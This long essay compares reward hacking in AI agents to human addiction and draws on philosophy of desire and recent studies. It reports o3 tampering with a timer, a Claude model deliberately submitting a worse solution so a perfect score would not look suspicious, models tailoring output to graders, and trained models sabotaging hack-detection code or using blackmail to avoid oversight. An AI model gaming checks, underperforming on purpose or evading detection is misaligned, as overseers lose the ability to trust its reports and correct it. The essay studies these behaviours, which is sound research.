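One medical case comes unusually close to Byrnes's thought experiment. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. She discovered that the stimulation also produced erotic sensations. These grew stronger when she ran the electrode continuously at 75% of full power and added short bursts at the maximum, but they never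 led to orgasm.

According to a passage from the paper reproduced in the psychology blog Mind Hacks's *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), at the worst point she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She got an ulcer on the finger that turned the dial, and she tampered with the device to make it stronger. She continued despite several episodes of abnormal heart rhythm. Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people could become addicted to deep brain stimulation.

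At times she begged someone to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she demanded it back after a short break. *The Erotic Button* says that she begged her family.

This looks like precommitment followed by a preference reversal, and no drug was involved. It shows that a person whose reward comes from a device can try to restrain her use of it. But her request, like a lock on the reward button, doesn't show whether she wanted the desire gone or only a few quiet hours with her family. The stimulation had also been a treatment for severe pain, so she may have had more than one reason to ask for it back.

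It is unclear how much she enjoyed it. In comments quoted by *The Erotic Button*, Berridge remarked that the experience sounded unappealing, yet the patient strongly wanted to repeat it. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, a 1963 report on two other patients, also found that people would stimulate themselves at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. But not every such patient objects. Mind Hacks mentions a man with Parkinson's disease who found that switching his implant on and off gave him a morphine-like feeling, and became fond of it.

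The woman also had a life before the electrode, and her family, health and ordinary routines could all have given her reasons to want the stimulator removed.

### A game-playing agent on a drug

An early attempt to reproduce addiction in a machine used the video game Snake, in which the player steers a snake around a grid to eat seeds. The snake grows with each seed, and the game ends if it hits the wall or itself. Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, added a second item that they called a drug. The drug gave more reward than a seed but made the snake grow much faster, so each dose made the rest of the game harder.

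The agent learned by Q-learning, which stores an estimate of future reward for each action in each situation. A healthy seed gave 20 points and one unit of length. The researchers trained agents in three versions of the game, repeating the training 20 times for each:

- In the first, the drug had no effect.
- In the second, it gave 30 points and four units of length.
- In the third, it gave 120 points and eight units of length.

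Agents in the first version scored best. In the other two, agents settled into a stable but worse way of playing and ate slightly more drugs than seeds, though the difference was not significant.

"Addiction" is too strong a word for this behavior. Behzadan and colleagues meant to extend Redish's model, but their drug is an ordinary reward that the agent can learn to predict, even if pursuing it is unwise, and nothing in the learning rule corresponds to D. They suggest that the agents were stuck on a mediocre strategy and that more exploration would fix the problem. They also derived a sufficient condition for addiction and say that the third version met it, but their figures don't satisfy the condition, which would require about 5.6 to be greater than 60.

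Still, the agents pursued immediate reward at the expense of their long-term score, which is how the paper defines addictive behavior. They had no second-order preference about this, because an agent of this kind has no representation of what it wants. It looks up the estimated value of each action in its current situation and usually takes the action with the highest value. In Frankfurt's terms it is a wanton, or perhaps something simpler. So an agent can behave badly by its own standard of long-term reward without having any preference against that behavior.

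### Testing the comparison point by point

Most addicts cared about other things before they took the drug, and they can judge the craving by those older values. If Byrnes's instructions work, the button agent has no older values, so it is much less likely than a person to object. A language model is closer to the addict. It learns about human concerns from text, and its developers may train it to be honest or helpful before they reward it for finishing programming tasks. If it came to care about honesty, it could have a reason to disown a habit of pleasing the grader. The late o3 checkpoint broke a promise even after recalling the leadership's view of broken promises, which shows that knowing about honesty isn't enough.

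In Redish's model, a drug also changes the learning signal in a way that experience can't correct, so the desire for it keeps growing until it overwhelms values that were once stronger. A button press doesn't change the signal in this way, so the desire for it levels off. This removes one cause of conflict and makes the agent less likely to object to its own reward-seeking. Reward hacking still resembles drug use in that it gets the score without the work, just as heroin activates receptors that evolved to respond to something else. That matters to the designers, who wanted the work, but it need not matter to the agent, just as few people give up heroin because of what their receptors evolved to do.

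Gambling shows that people can become addicted without a drug. Clark mentions a study in which 26% of people with a gambling disorder recalled a big win, averaging $620, the first time they gambled. Shimomura and colleagues propose one way an ordinary reward could become hard to resist. They imagine a man who goes to the pub after work every day, a routine of about ten steps from clearing his desk to ordering a beer. After years of never hesitating, his brain may value each step only by how close it is to the beer, with one number scaling all ten values.

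When he starts to resist, he lingers along the way and the beer comes later than his brain expects, so the shared number falls, say from 1 to 0.6. If he then gives in, a beer worth 1 is 0.4 better than expected, and his brain learns from it as though it were better than usual. This happens every time he resists for a while and then gives in. A learner with a separate value for each step wouldn't have this problem, because its value for the beer itself would stay at 1. The model is a hypothesis about people, but it requires only a learner that compresses its experience too rigidly, which an artificial agent could also do. Such an agent might have a conflict that Redish's formula wouldn't predict.

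Addiction usually damages the addict. *The Erotic Button* reports that the IQ of the woman with the electrode fell 11 points from 99, though her years of pain and treatment make the cause uncertain. *The selective D3Receptor antagonist VK4-116 reverses loss of insight* found that rats that had taken cocaine did worse on a task that required them to combine two things they had learned separately. Training an agent on reward, by contrast, often makes it more capable. Its reward-seeking may never cause it to lose a job or forget an appointment, so it lacks many of the reasons people have to quit.

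Greater competence could also make an agent more likely to object to its own reward-seeking. A more capable agent can better predict that it will give in later, and the earlier examples of preference reversal depended on this foresight. If it cares about the people who use its work, it may also see that its growing skill at satisfying graders is hurting them. By contrast, an addict whose judgement is failing may be less able to recognise the reasons to quit, even as they grow stronger.

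Withdrawal gives people another reason to wish they had never started, and a strong reason to take the next dose. Some theories hold that the body adapts to a drug until the user needs it just to feel normal. An agent that gets no presses receives no reward, but it gets no penalty either unless its designers add one, and if it keeps learning, its desire fades. Human cravings are more persistent. Redish points out that simple decay poorly describes how animals lose a learned response, because the response can return after it seems to have gone. An agent that could lose its desire after a few unrewarded presses has less need to wish for a cure than an addict does, and could get one far more easily if it wanted one.

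Finally, other people blame addicts, and many addicts come to blame themselves. Blame can have this effect only on someone who cares what others think or has learned to judge as they do. Byrnes's button agent cares only whether people press the button.

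## Where people's judgements of their own desires come from

An addict who blames himself is judging one of his own desires. Byrnes thinks people do this mostly because of a social drive he calls Approval Reward. He describes its consequences in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, where he accepts that such judgements also have other sources, including the reasoning that leads an agent to protect what it already wants.

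### A drive that reacts to thoughts

Byrnes thinks the brain's reward function is made up of dozens of innate drives. One of them, Approval Reward, acts most strongly when two people are paying attention to each other. Suppose a man tells a friend that he has stopped smoking. His brain produces a positive reward if she looks pleased and a negative one if she looks disappointed. He comes to want her to like both him and what he does.

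The drive then extends to approval he only imagines. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes explains this using the fear of spiders. Someone who hears that a spider is behind him feels nervous before he sees it, because his brain has learned to connect the idea of a spider with the reaction to one. In the same way, the man can get a faint reward when alone by imagining how his friend would react.

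A smoker can think about how a cigarette tastes, or about himself as someone who craves cigarettes. The second thought includes a sense of how he looks to other people. If the people he admires look down on smokers, that thought brings a negative reward, even if he hasn't smoked and nobody knows about the craving. His brain learns to rate wanting a cigarette as bad while it still rates the cigarette as good. He then experiences the craving as an urge that comes over him, and the wish to quit as what he really wants. If his friends admired smokers and laughed at people who worried about their health, he might instead experience smoking as what he really wants, and worry about his health as something that comes over him.

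According to Byrnes, people endorse roughly the desires that would impress their friends and idols if those friends and idols could read minds. They can't, but a person's reward function can respond to thoughts directly.

The button agent of the earlier examples objected to its desire only when pressing would keep it from an afternoon's work. Approval Reward could make it object even when it has nothing else to do. If an afternoon of pressing is worth 4 and an idle afternoon is worth 0, the agent without this drive refuses to have the desire deleted. Suppose it now has the drive and admires people who despise button-pressing. If the thought of itself as a button-craver comes to have a value of −5, keeping the desire is worth −1 in total and losing it is worth 0, so the agent accepts the deletion. The deletion proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumed that a desire matters only through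 the acts it causes.

### Why rewarding a robot for following rules is different

Byrnes doesn't think programmers could get the same result by rewarding good behavior. He imagines someone who secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following rules. (If she did it openly, the robot would simply want the button pressed.) He expects that the robot would want her to notice it following rules, and would be willing to deceive her, but wouldn't come to take pride in following them.

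The reason is that her reward depends on what she sees. Suppose the robot starts out valuing rule-following whether or not anyone is watching. Following rules unwatched brings no reward, so the robot soon stops valuing it, just as the button agent stopped valuing other red buttons. It still values following rules in front of her. A person with Approval Reward imagines an audience when no one is watching, so following rules unwatched still brings some reward.

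Even a robot that valued rule-following for its own sake might have no opinion about its desires. A programmer would give the same reward to a robot that follows a rule proudly and one that follows it while waiting for a chance to cheat, because the programmer sees the same behavior from both. Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it ignores the agent's thoughts, and says that nearly all reward functions in the research literature are behaviorist.

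Byrnes's argument works only if the robot can tell when somebody is watching. If it can't, nothing in its training separates following rules from being seen to follow them, and it may become an ordinary rule-follower, much as Turner's robot ends up caring about trash. But a capable agent will often be able to tell. The late o3 checkpoint is some evidence for Byrnes's side, because its honesty depended heavily on what it believed its grader rewarded.

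### What reflection would change

Byrnes expects reflection to change little about what an agent wants if it has no Approval Reward. He allows for some complications, such as the agent discovering that what it wanted doesn't exist, at least not as it had imagined. An agent with Approval Reward could turn against its urges as people do, and might change even more than they do, because software will probably have more ways to modify itself.

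Such an agent would also have less reason to protect its current desires. If the people it admires respect someone who grows and changes their mind, it will want to be like that. Byrnes qualifies this in a footnote. The drive also produces an ordinary desire to impress real people in the future, which the agent has reason to preserve. The agent's values may also settle into a mildly stable pattern, because its judgements affect whom it admires and those people affect its judgements.

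We can't tell from this account which desires the agent will reject. If the people it admires are proud of beating tests by any means, it may be proud of its reward hacking. Wanting approval could even make someone dislike that very desire, since a person whose friends admire independence may be ashamed of caring what they think. Similarly, an agent that seeks its grader's approval could come to dislike this about itself because it wanted someone else's approval.

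The agent could also get rid of its shame by changing whose approval it seeks. One commenter on Byrnes's essay reported deliberately replacing the imagined person whose approval they sought with a fictional character. The commenter had been "pathologically selfless", but afterwards felt pride in selfish acts and was hardly affected by the deaths of loved ones. This is one person's account of their own mind, but it shows a problem for the prediction. In the button example, deleting the desire raises the agent's total from −1 to 0, but keeping the desire and losing the shame would raise it to 4.

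Whether the agent would take the second option depends on how it feels about the plan. If the people it admires now would despise someone who picked new idols to excuse a craving, the thought of doing so will bring a negative reward too. People seem to vary in how they feel about such plans. Some drinkers would be ashamed to look for friends who drink more, while others end up with such friends without thinking of it as a plan.

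### How well supported the proposal is

The brain learns its concepts from experience, so an innate drive can't be set in advance to respond to the pattern of activity that means "my friend is pleased with me". Byrnes suggests that the brain first learns from its own case what the idea of pleasure feels like. In this proposal, the brain briefly stops attending to its own bodily state when it detects another person. Any feeling it represents in that fraction of a second is probably one it attributes to the other person, so the drive can respond to it.

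Another person's apparent pleasure is rewarding if the brain classes her as a friend, and her apparent displeasure is rewarding if it classes her as an enemy. The reward is larger when the encounter seems important. This would explain compassion and spite, and Byrnes thinks it also explains the wish to be admired. The mechanism reacts most strongly when someone makes eye contact or calls out to us, which is usually when she is thinking about us. So we often learn to want her to be pleased when she thinks about us.

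Byrnes says his confidence falls as the argument goes on. He is sure of the general division between learned concepts and innate drives, but calls the specific social circuits much more speculative and "oversimplified at best". He can only guess where in the hypothalamus the relevant cells are. The May 2026 preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, is still labelled a sketch in its title. Experiments have found that rats will choose a path that benefits another rat, and will free a trapped rat if they feel friendly towards it. Byrnes points out that something simpler could explain these results, such as rats finding the sound of a happy squeak rewarding.

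The step from wanting approval to judging one's own desires matters most here, and it has even less support. People with little or no Approval Reward, who Byrnes thinks include many sociopaths, would be a useful test. If the theory is right, they should seldom want to lose an urge unless it interferes with something else they want. When a commenter asked how the theory applied to sociopaths' reflections on their own desires, Byrnes first said he didn't know. In May 2026 he added that the evidence made sense in his model after all, though a prediction made beforehand would have been more convincing.

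Psychologists also disagree about whether people inherit a special motive of this sort. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a widely held view that people have a dedicated mental system for learning, following and enforcing social rules. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, argues against inherited mechanisms specialised for rules and proposes that culture produces these abilities. Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, list several other explanations, including ordinary reinforcement learning and a general tendency to reduce prediction errors. If Heyes is right, an artificial agent might learn to judge its own desires if trained in the right way, without a purpose-built drive.

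A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that because the world is too complicated to calculate every consequence, asking what one's community would approve of may be a sensible shortcut, and that a clever AI might discover it independently. Byrnes replied that a clever agent would also understand why the shortcut works and drop it when it stopped working. For example, he normally wears boots in the snow, but because he knows the reason for the rule, he sometimes goes without them. He thinks people's drive for approval is innate because the behavior appears early and reliably, and because people can't stop caring about admiration even when it brings them nothing else.

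Another commenter doubted that the idea has clear limits. Byrnes uses it to explain how someone can save for three months to buy a car, since pride makes each sacrifice feel good at the time. If it can explain saving money, it is hard to see what it couldn't explain. Byrnes answered a similar complaint by saying that Approval Reward is one of many drives. A hungry person may plan a trip across town for food despite feeling embarrassed about it, so Approval Reward isn't what motivates the plan. The reply makes clear that the theory isn't meant to cover everything, but it gives no method for telling, in a disputed case, whether someone acted from pride or simply wanted the car.

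Some readers also thought that an AI with the drive might not care about human approval, just as people don't care whether birds approve of their lunch. Byrnes said that discussing this properly would require a much more detailed plan for the AI. He has strong concerns about whether the drive would work in an artificial agent, but no proof that it wouldn't.

### Whether reflection has an authority of its own

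Byrnes thinks that urges and desires both come from the brain's reward function, though largely from different parts of it. He recalls a funder of AI safety work telling him, mistakenly in his view, that urges come from human nature while desires come from reason. Many philosophers would say that Byrnes is answering a different question from theirs. He explains what causes a person to side with one desire against another, while they want to know what makes that stance the person's own view rather than just another impulse.

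Frankfurt argued in 1971 that the unwilling addict's second-order volition puts him on the side of his desire to refrain. Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order desire is only another desire. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, quotes his question: "What gives these volitions any special relation to 'oneself'?" Someone could be a wanton about his second-order desires, having them without caring which of them wins. The same question would arise about a third-order desire, and so on without end. Frankfurt had said that a person can stop this regress by committing himself decisively to a desire, but Watson thought this was arbitrary because it amounts to refusing to go further.

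Frankfurt replied in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* by comparing the commitment to checking a sum, an example summarised in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Frankfurt II* notes. A person who adds up a column of figures could go on checking the answer for ever, but at some point he decides that it is right. If he stops because he is confident that further checks would agree, stopping isn't arbitrary. Similarly, a person can settle on a desire because he sees no conflict that more reflection would bring out. Frankfurt called this being wholehearted, and the philosopher P. S. Greenspan says the idea was originally a way to stop the regress.

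This answers the charge that stopping is arbitrary, but it seems less successful on Watson's other question, about why the result should represent the person. A sum has a right answer that doesn't depend on how confident anyone is, whereas it isn't clear what would make a judgement about a desire right. Someone brought up to despise his own ambitions might reject them wholeheartedly, and find no conflict however long he looked. Peeters similarly concludes that Frankfurt's later ideas stop the regress but are not enough for an account of what makes someone a person.

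Watson preferred to distinguish valuing something from wanting it. People deciding what to do usually ask which course of action is worth taking, and seldom ask which of their desires should move them to act. A mother who drinks may judge that an evening with her children is worth more than an evening in the bar. Her judgement is about the evenings, and she wants to lose the craving because it conflicts with that judgement. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, Watson later conceded that people sometimes act freely on a desire without thinking it best, because the activity is fun or thrilling. So people who don't do what they value most haven't always been overpowered by a desire.

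David Lewis proposed in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) that to value something is to desire to desire it. His example was an addict who desires his high but wants not to desire it, and so doesn't value it. On this view, values would be second-order desires, which would reconcile Watson's account with Frankfurt's. Lewis also thought that what is valuable depends on what people would desire to desire if they imagined it as fully and vividly as possible. An addict who had never pictured a sober life in any detail might be wrong about whether it was good.

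If Lewis and Byrnes are both right, what a person values depends largely on what she thinks her friends and idols would admire. That sounds wrong for someone who defends an unpopular cause, but Byrnes would probably say that she has other idols, perhaps historical or fictional. One of his readers recalled Adam Smith's view that people want to deserve praise as well as receive it, and that they judge themselves through an imagined impartial spectator. If that spectator is impartial enough, it may approve only of what there is good reason to do. It is then hard to tell whether the person is seeking approval or following reasons.

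Even if Byrnes is right about the cause, these judgements could still have authority. Many children learn arithmetic to please a teacher, and their sums are still correct. But his account makes it harder to infer authority from the feeling of endorsement, since the drive would produce the same feeling whether or not the judgement was sound.

### Reward as evidence

Someone might also reject a reward because it is misleading, regardless of what others think of it. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) makes a proposal based on this idea. In standard reinforcement learning, reward both corrects the agent's estimates and defines its goal. It is hard to find anything in people that does both. If reward is the brain's innate signal for things like food and sex, then love and science are only ways of getting that signal, and the best possible life would consist of pressing a button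 to produce it. If reward is instead the achievement of goals people have acquired, such as proving a theorem, then something else has to explain how they learned those goals, because learning already requires a target.

De Font-Reaulx treats the reward signal as evidence about what he calls "basic value", a quantity that the mind estimates and tries to obtain. He compares this with sight, where the brain uses light on the retina to judge how far away an object is, but the judgement is about the object. On this view, a manufactured reward is like an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know what causes it. An agent that understood this would have no reason to wirehead, because it would only be misleading itself about what it wanted. Basic value needn't exist outside the mind for an agent to pursue it, just as someone can devote his life to holiness even if holiness isn't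 real.

In the mathematical version, a hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value of each outcome. The agent has a degree of belief b(θ) in each possibility and updates it after every signal o by Bayes' rule:

b_new(θ) ∝ P(o | θ) · b(θ)

The middle term is the probability of getting that signal if θ were true. If the agent's model is sound and the signals aren't systematically misleading, its estimates converge on the true values. Temporal-difference learning also converges on them under suitable conditions, as long as the signal equals basic value on average. It fails if, for example, healthy eating is what matters but the signal responds to sugar.

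So an ordinary temporal-difference learner can't discount a manufactured reward, because it moves its estimate towards every signal in the same way, whatever produced it. An example with invented numbers shows what a better learner would do. Suppose a button press is really worth either 1 or 0, and the agent initially thinks there is a 10% chance that it is worth 1. A genuine signal is right nine times in ten, while a signal wired to the button always reads 1. The table gives the agent's estimate of what a press is worth under different beliefs about the wiring.

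| Presses so far | Trusts the signal | Thinks wiring is as likely as not | Knows about the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The agent that trusts the signal is soon convinced, like Byrnes's button agent. The agent that knows about the wiring learns nothing from the presses. The undecided agent is impressed at first but then becomes more doubtful, because a genuine signal would sometimes read 0, and a long run of perfect scores suggests that someone has wired the signal.

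To do this, the agent must keep its estimate of value separate from the signal, have some idea of how the signal arises, and have evidence about value from another source. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who wants a donut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less. She changes her mind only because she already believes that calories matter. The button agent has no such belief because its programmers removed its other sources of reward. If it learned about the wiring, it might return to its first guess about button presses, but it would have no evidence that anything else was worth more.

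Knowing about the wiring also makes no difference to an agent that wants the signal itself, because for that agent the signal doesn't stand for anything it could misrepresent. In forum comments posted as paul dfr, de Font-Reaulx calls this the "constitutive" reading of reward and takes it to be the textbook one.

The comparison with illusions may also explain how people can reject a desire and still have it. In a well-known drawing, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after one measures them. If reward works the same way, an addict can conclude that a drug is worthless and still crave it. De Font-Reaulx, however, says that reasoning can revise the brain's estimates of value directly. If it always revised them fully, the craving would disappear once the addict judged the drug worthless. His account therefore fits addiction only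 if the correction is often incomplete, as it would be if the drug kept adding a surge to the learning signal that the addict knew about but couldn't subtract.

The paul dfr comments add that an agent unsure of its reward signal should hesitate over irreversible acts, since later evidence may show it was wrong about what was valuable. This would make the button agent less eager to seize the button. It might also make the agent reluctant to have its desire deleted, and a lock that someone could later remove would suit it better.

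### What an artificial agent would need

On Byrnes's account, an agent that learns by reinforcement would need a reward function that responds to its thoughts about its own desires. It would also have to admire people who look down on reward-seeking. He says that programmers would have to put the drive in deliberately and that nobody yet knows how. An AI wouldn't grow up at human speed, with a human body, among other people, so copying the human version might not work. (He treats language models separately, because they learn from what people have written.)

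Frankfurt's account requires an agent to represent its desires, want one of them not to move it, and have no unresolved conflict about this. It doesn't require a social drive. Under Lewis's definition, the agent must want not to desire presses. A planner that accepts having this desire deleted in the morning so that it can work all afternoon may already qualify, if wanting this for the sake of the work is enough. Watson's account requires a judgement about what is worth doing that can differ from what moves the agent. The simulated addict whose planning level prefers food while its habits favour the drug has something like this, although its planning level also learned its values from reward. An agent that met de Font-Reaulx's conditions could reject a manufactured reward without having any opinion about its desires. It would disown its reward-seeking only if it noticed that it was still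 seeking something it had stopped believing in.

An experimenter could tell some of these agents apart by changing their beliefs. If an agent rejects its desire for presses because of Approval Reward, it should become more comfortable with the desire when it learns that the people it admires now approve of button-pressing. An agent that rejects the presses as misleading evidence should change its mind only if it learns something new about the wiring or what the presses are worth.

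## What language models say and do about their own reward-seeking

A language model is trained on a great deal of human opinion about cheating and addiction before it receives any reward. This text includes school rules, memoirs by recovering drinkers, and arguments about whether using a loophole is wrong. So the model can generate text that condemns reward hacking without Approval Reward or any other drive built for the purpose.

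A language model's condemnation of reward-seeking is hard to interpret. The model may be imitating what a well-behaved assistant would say, or it may hold the judgement, in the sense that the judgement affects what it does when nobody has asked for its opinion. Both could be true, as they are of a child who picks up a phrase from her parents and comes to live by it. Developers also reward models for saying the right things, so the disapproval could itself be a product of reward.

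### What models say after they hack

METR, which tests what AI models can do, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had reward-hacked in 39 of 128 runs on one set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set. In one case, o3 was supposed to make a program faster but tampered with the timer instead. When METR asked o3 ten times whether such behavior fitted the user's intentions, it answered no every time.

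This makes it unlikely that the model had misunderstood the task. But METR asked what the user wanted, and an agent can know that without wanting the same thing. Even Frankfurt's wanton, who has no preferences about which of his desires he acts on, could answer correctly.

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to answer a request and then write a confession, which reports whether it followed its instructions. A grader scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. Across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases.

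Because the confession is scored separately, admitting to a hack doesn't lower the model's score on the task, which is probably why the method works. But a model interested only in reward would also hack to raise its task score and then confess to raise its confession score. These confessions are useful to developers, but they don't show whether the model minds what it is confessing to.

Anthropic publishes a report called a system card with each new model, and some of these discuss the model's welfare. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes "answer thrashing" during training. The model worked out that the answer to a maths problem was 24 but kept writing 48, which a faulty answer key rewarded. It grew agitated in its written reasoning and suggested that a demon had possessed it.

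This sounds more like Frankfurt's unwilling addict than anything else these models have written. The model seems to be pulled in two directions, siding with one while acting on the other. However, it was objecting to a wrong answer, and nothing suggests it knew that reward had produced the habit. People have also written a lot about losing control of themselves, so the model may have borrowed their language even if the conflict was real.

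Other cards describe models that think about how their work will look. Højmark and colleagues report that early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and tailored their output to it. The card for Claude Mythos describes a model that got unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model understood that people would disapprove and used that knowledge to avoid getting caught.

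A model's disapproval of grader-following can itself be an attempt to satisfy graders. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, a model decides to do what users want rather than what the grader wants, reasoning that graders will reward this choice.

### How hacking spread to other misconduct

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on coding tasks it could cheat on, which they chose from Anthropic's own training. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. It reasoned about harmful goals and cooperated with malicious actors. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs.

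The researchers then repeated the training but told the model in the prompt that hacking was acceptable, a technique called "inoculation prompting". The model still hacked more than 99% of the time, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90%. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which developers train a model on examples of bad behavior and change the prompts to ask for that behavior explicitly. Across four settings, this reduced how much of the bad behavior the model learned, with little loss of the skills it was meant to learn.

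In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced Anthropic's main results with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They made the tests for 103 programming problems incorrect, so that an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by writing the expected answers into its code. They then put the trained models into invented situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect the model's misbehavior. In another, it could frame a human trader for breaking the rules and gain more influence.

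Misconduct rose as the models learned to hack, but not in runs where they never did. When the training prompt said that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", the models learned to hack but showed about as little misconduct as those that hadn't.

The pattern isn't universal. Jose and Stastny mention another replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit from the permission prompt. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found that a model trained to hack real coding tasks became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but did not become broadly malicious.

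### Whether the model's view of its own conduct matters

A possible reason permission makes a difference, even though the model cheats either way, is that training changes what kind of character the model takes itself to be. In the text it learned from, people who cheat on tests are often dishonest in other ways. Cheating would then push the model towards that sort of character unless the prompt gave an innocent reason for it, as the rules of poker do for bluffing.

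Wang and colleagues compared activity inside GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice, and found a "toxic persona" pattern that fits this explanation. Strengthening the pattern made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. Some reasoning models that they rewarded for wrong answers also began to mention characters such as a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning. But these models had mostly learned from bad advice or insecure code, so the same mechanism may not explain what happens when a model cheats on tests.

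Another, less psychological explanation is that a model prompted to hack can do so because of the prompt, so there is less pressure during training to change how it behaves without one. Wichers and colleagues found that the prompts that drew out the most bad behavior before training worked best. We would expect this if the prompts work by leaving the model less to learn, whatever it thinks of its own conduct.

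Before reward training, Jose and Stastny trained their model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. One was an article about how AI safety researchers had learned to love the hack. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even under hostile prompting and in debate, and it judged its own cheating more favourably when shown examples of it.

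This model's opinion of hacking did not protect it from becoming worse. On an overall measure of misconduct, runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for runs that had learned to hack without documents or a permission prompt. A permission prompt still helped the model that had read the documents, although one version of the prompt worked unreliably.

Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the link between hacking and misconduct despite their cheerful message. In a separate experiment, they used documents to connect hacking with particular ethical stances, and the model adopted those stances once it learned to hack. So it was easier to add a new association with documents than to replace an old one. The comparison is imperfect because the model given the documents already misbehaved more in the blackmail scenario before any reward training,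 and it learned to hack sooner. Still, the model's statements about hacking poorly predicted how learning to hack would change it.

The permission prompt doesn't fully prevent misbehavior. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on examples of insecure code, lies and a Hitler persona, with prompts that made the behavior acceptable. The models then answered ordinary questions well, but they misbehaved when a prompt resembled the one used in training, even if its meaning was the opposite. Training a model on its own outputs, or including written reasoning in the examples, weakened this effect but didn't remove it. These experiments didn't use reinforcement learning, so they may exaggerate the problem for models like Anthropic's. Still, a model that had simply concluded that its behavior was innocent shouldn't misbehave just because a prompt resembles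 the training prompt.

If the explanation based on character is nevertheless correct, the model has absorbed the human judgement that cheating is bad, and this judgement makes its conduct worse. The unwilling addict's judgement opposes his desire, whereas the model keeps hacking nearly every time and also engages in blackmail, rather like someone who cheats once, decides he is a cheat, and acts accordingly. The permission result is good evidence that a model's learned associations affect what reward training does to it, but it doesn't suggest that the model wants to stop.

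### How much a model knows about its own hacking

A model's statement that it wouldn't hack is only useful if the model can predict its own behavior. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this in *Strangers to Themselves* with twelve models or model versions from six companies. They measured how often each one misbehaved or made mistakes in nine evaluations, including one for reward hacking, then asked it to predict its own rates in different situations. They also asked it how often "capable AI agents in general" would do the same things, to check whether accurate self-predictions depended on self-knowledge.

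The table gives the correlation between predictions and behavior. A score of 1 means the predictions tracked the differences between situations perfectly, and 0 means they carried no information.

| Basis of the prediction | Average of nine evaluations | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Model's estimate for itself, from a description | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Model's estimate for AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 | 0.25 |
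| Model's estimate for itself, after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Model's estimate for AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Other models' estimates for themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Other models' actual behavior | 0.53 | 0.89 |

Blandfort and Pawar found that when a model read a description of a situation and predicted whether it would reward hack, its prediction had almost no value. Its predictions were more accurate when it was asked about AI agents in general, but the best predictor was how other models behaved. The most capable models were not clearly better at predicting their own behavior.

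The reward-hacking column is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than the results from evaluations where models differed more. Models tend to hack in the same situations, and only about a tenth of the reliable variation was specific to a particular model, so each model had little private knowledge to report. Self-reports also did badly in the evaluations where models differed more, such as one in which they had to follow a company's policies.

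The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. On behaviors where a high rate is harmful, models estimated their own rate at about 15 percentage points below the rate for AI agents in general. In an evaluation of whether models give up a correct answer under pressure, Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never do so, but it predicted the same of capable assistants in general.

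Blandfort and Pawar's results concern models' forecasts of their own behavior, not their attitudes toward it. A drinker may badly underestimate how much he drinks and still hate drinking. The findings therefore count heavily against a model's statement "I wouldn't do that" and less heavily against "I would rather not do that". They still give a reason to doubt the second statement, because if a model's account of its behavior is mostly a favourably biased picture of AI assistants in general, its account of its preferences may be too.

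A model's answers can also depend on the context in which it is asked. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary conversations and insecure code. Even when the code made up 90% of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they asked it to format its answers like code, the rate was 25%. A researcher who interviews a coding model in a friendly chat could therefore miss misalignment that appears in contexts resembling its coding work.

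Perhaps developers could train a model to predict its own behavior better. Blandfort and Pawar tried this by training four models on records of their own behavior. The models learned to predict the kind of behavior in the records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. Showing a model its record seems more promising, since it raised the correlation for reward hacking to 0.44. A separate model given the same record did slightly better, at 0.48.

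### Whether stated preferences affect behavior

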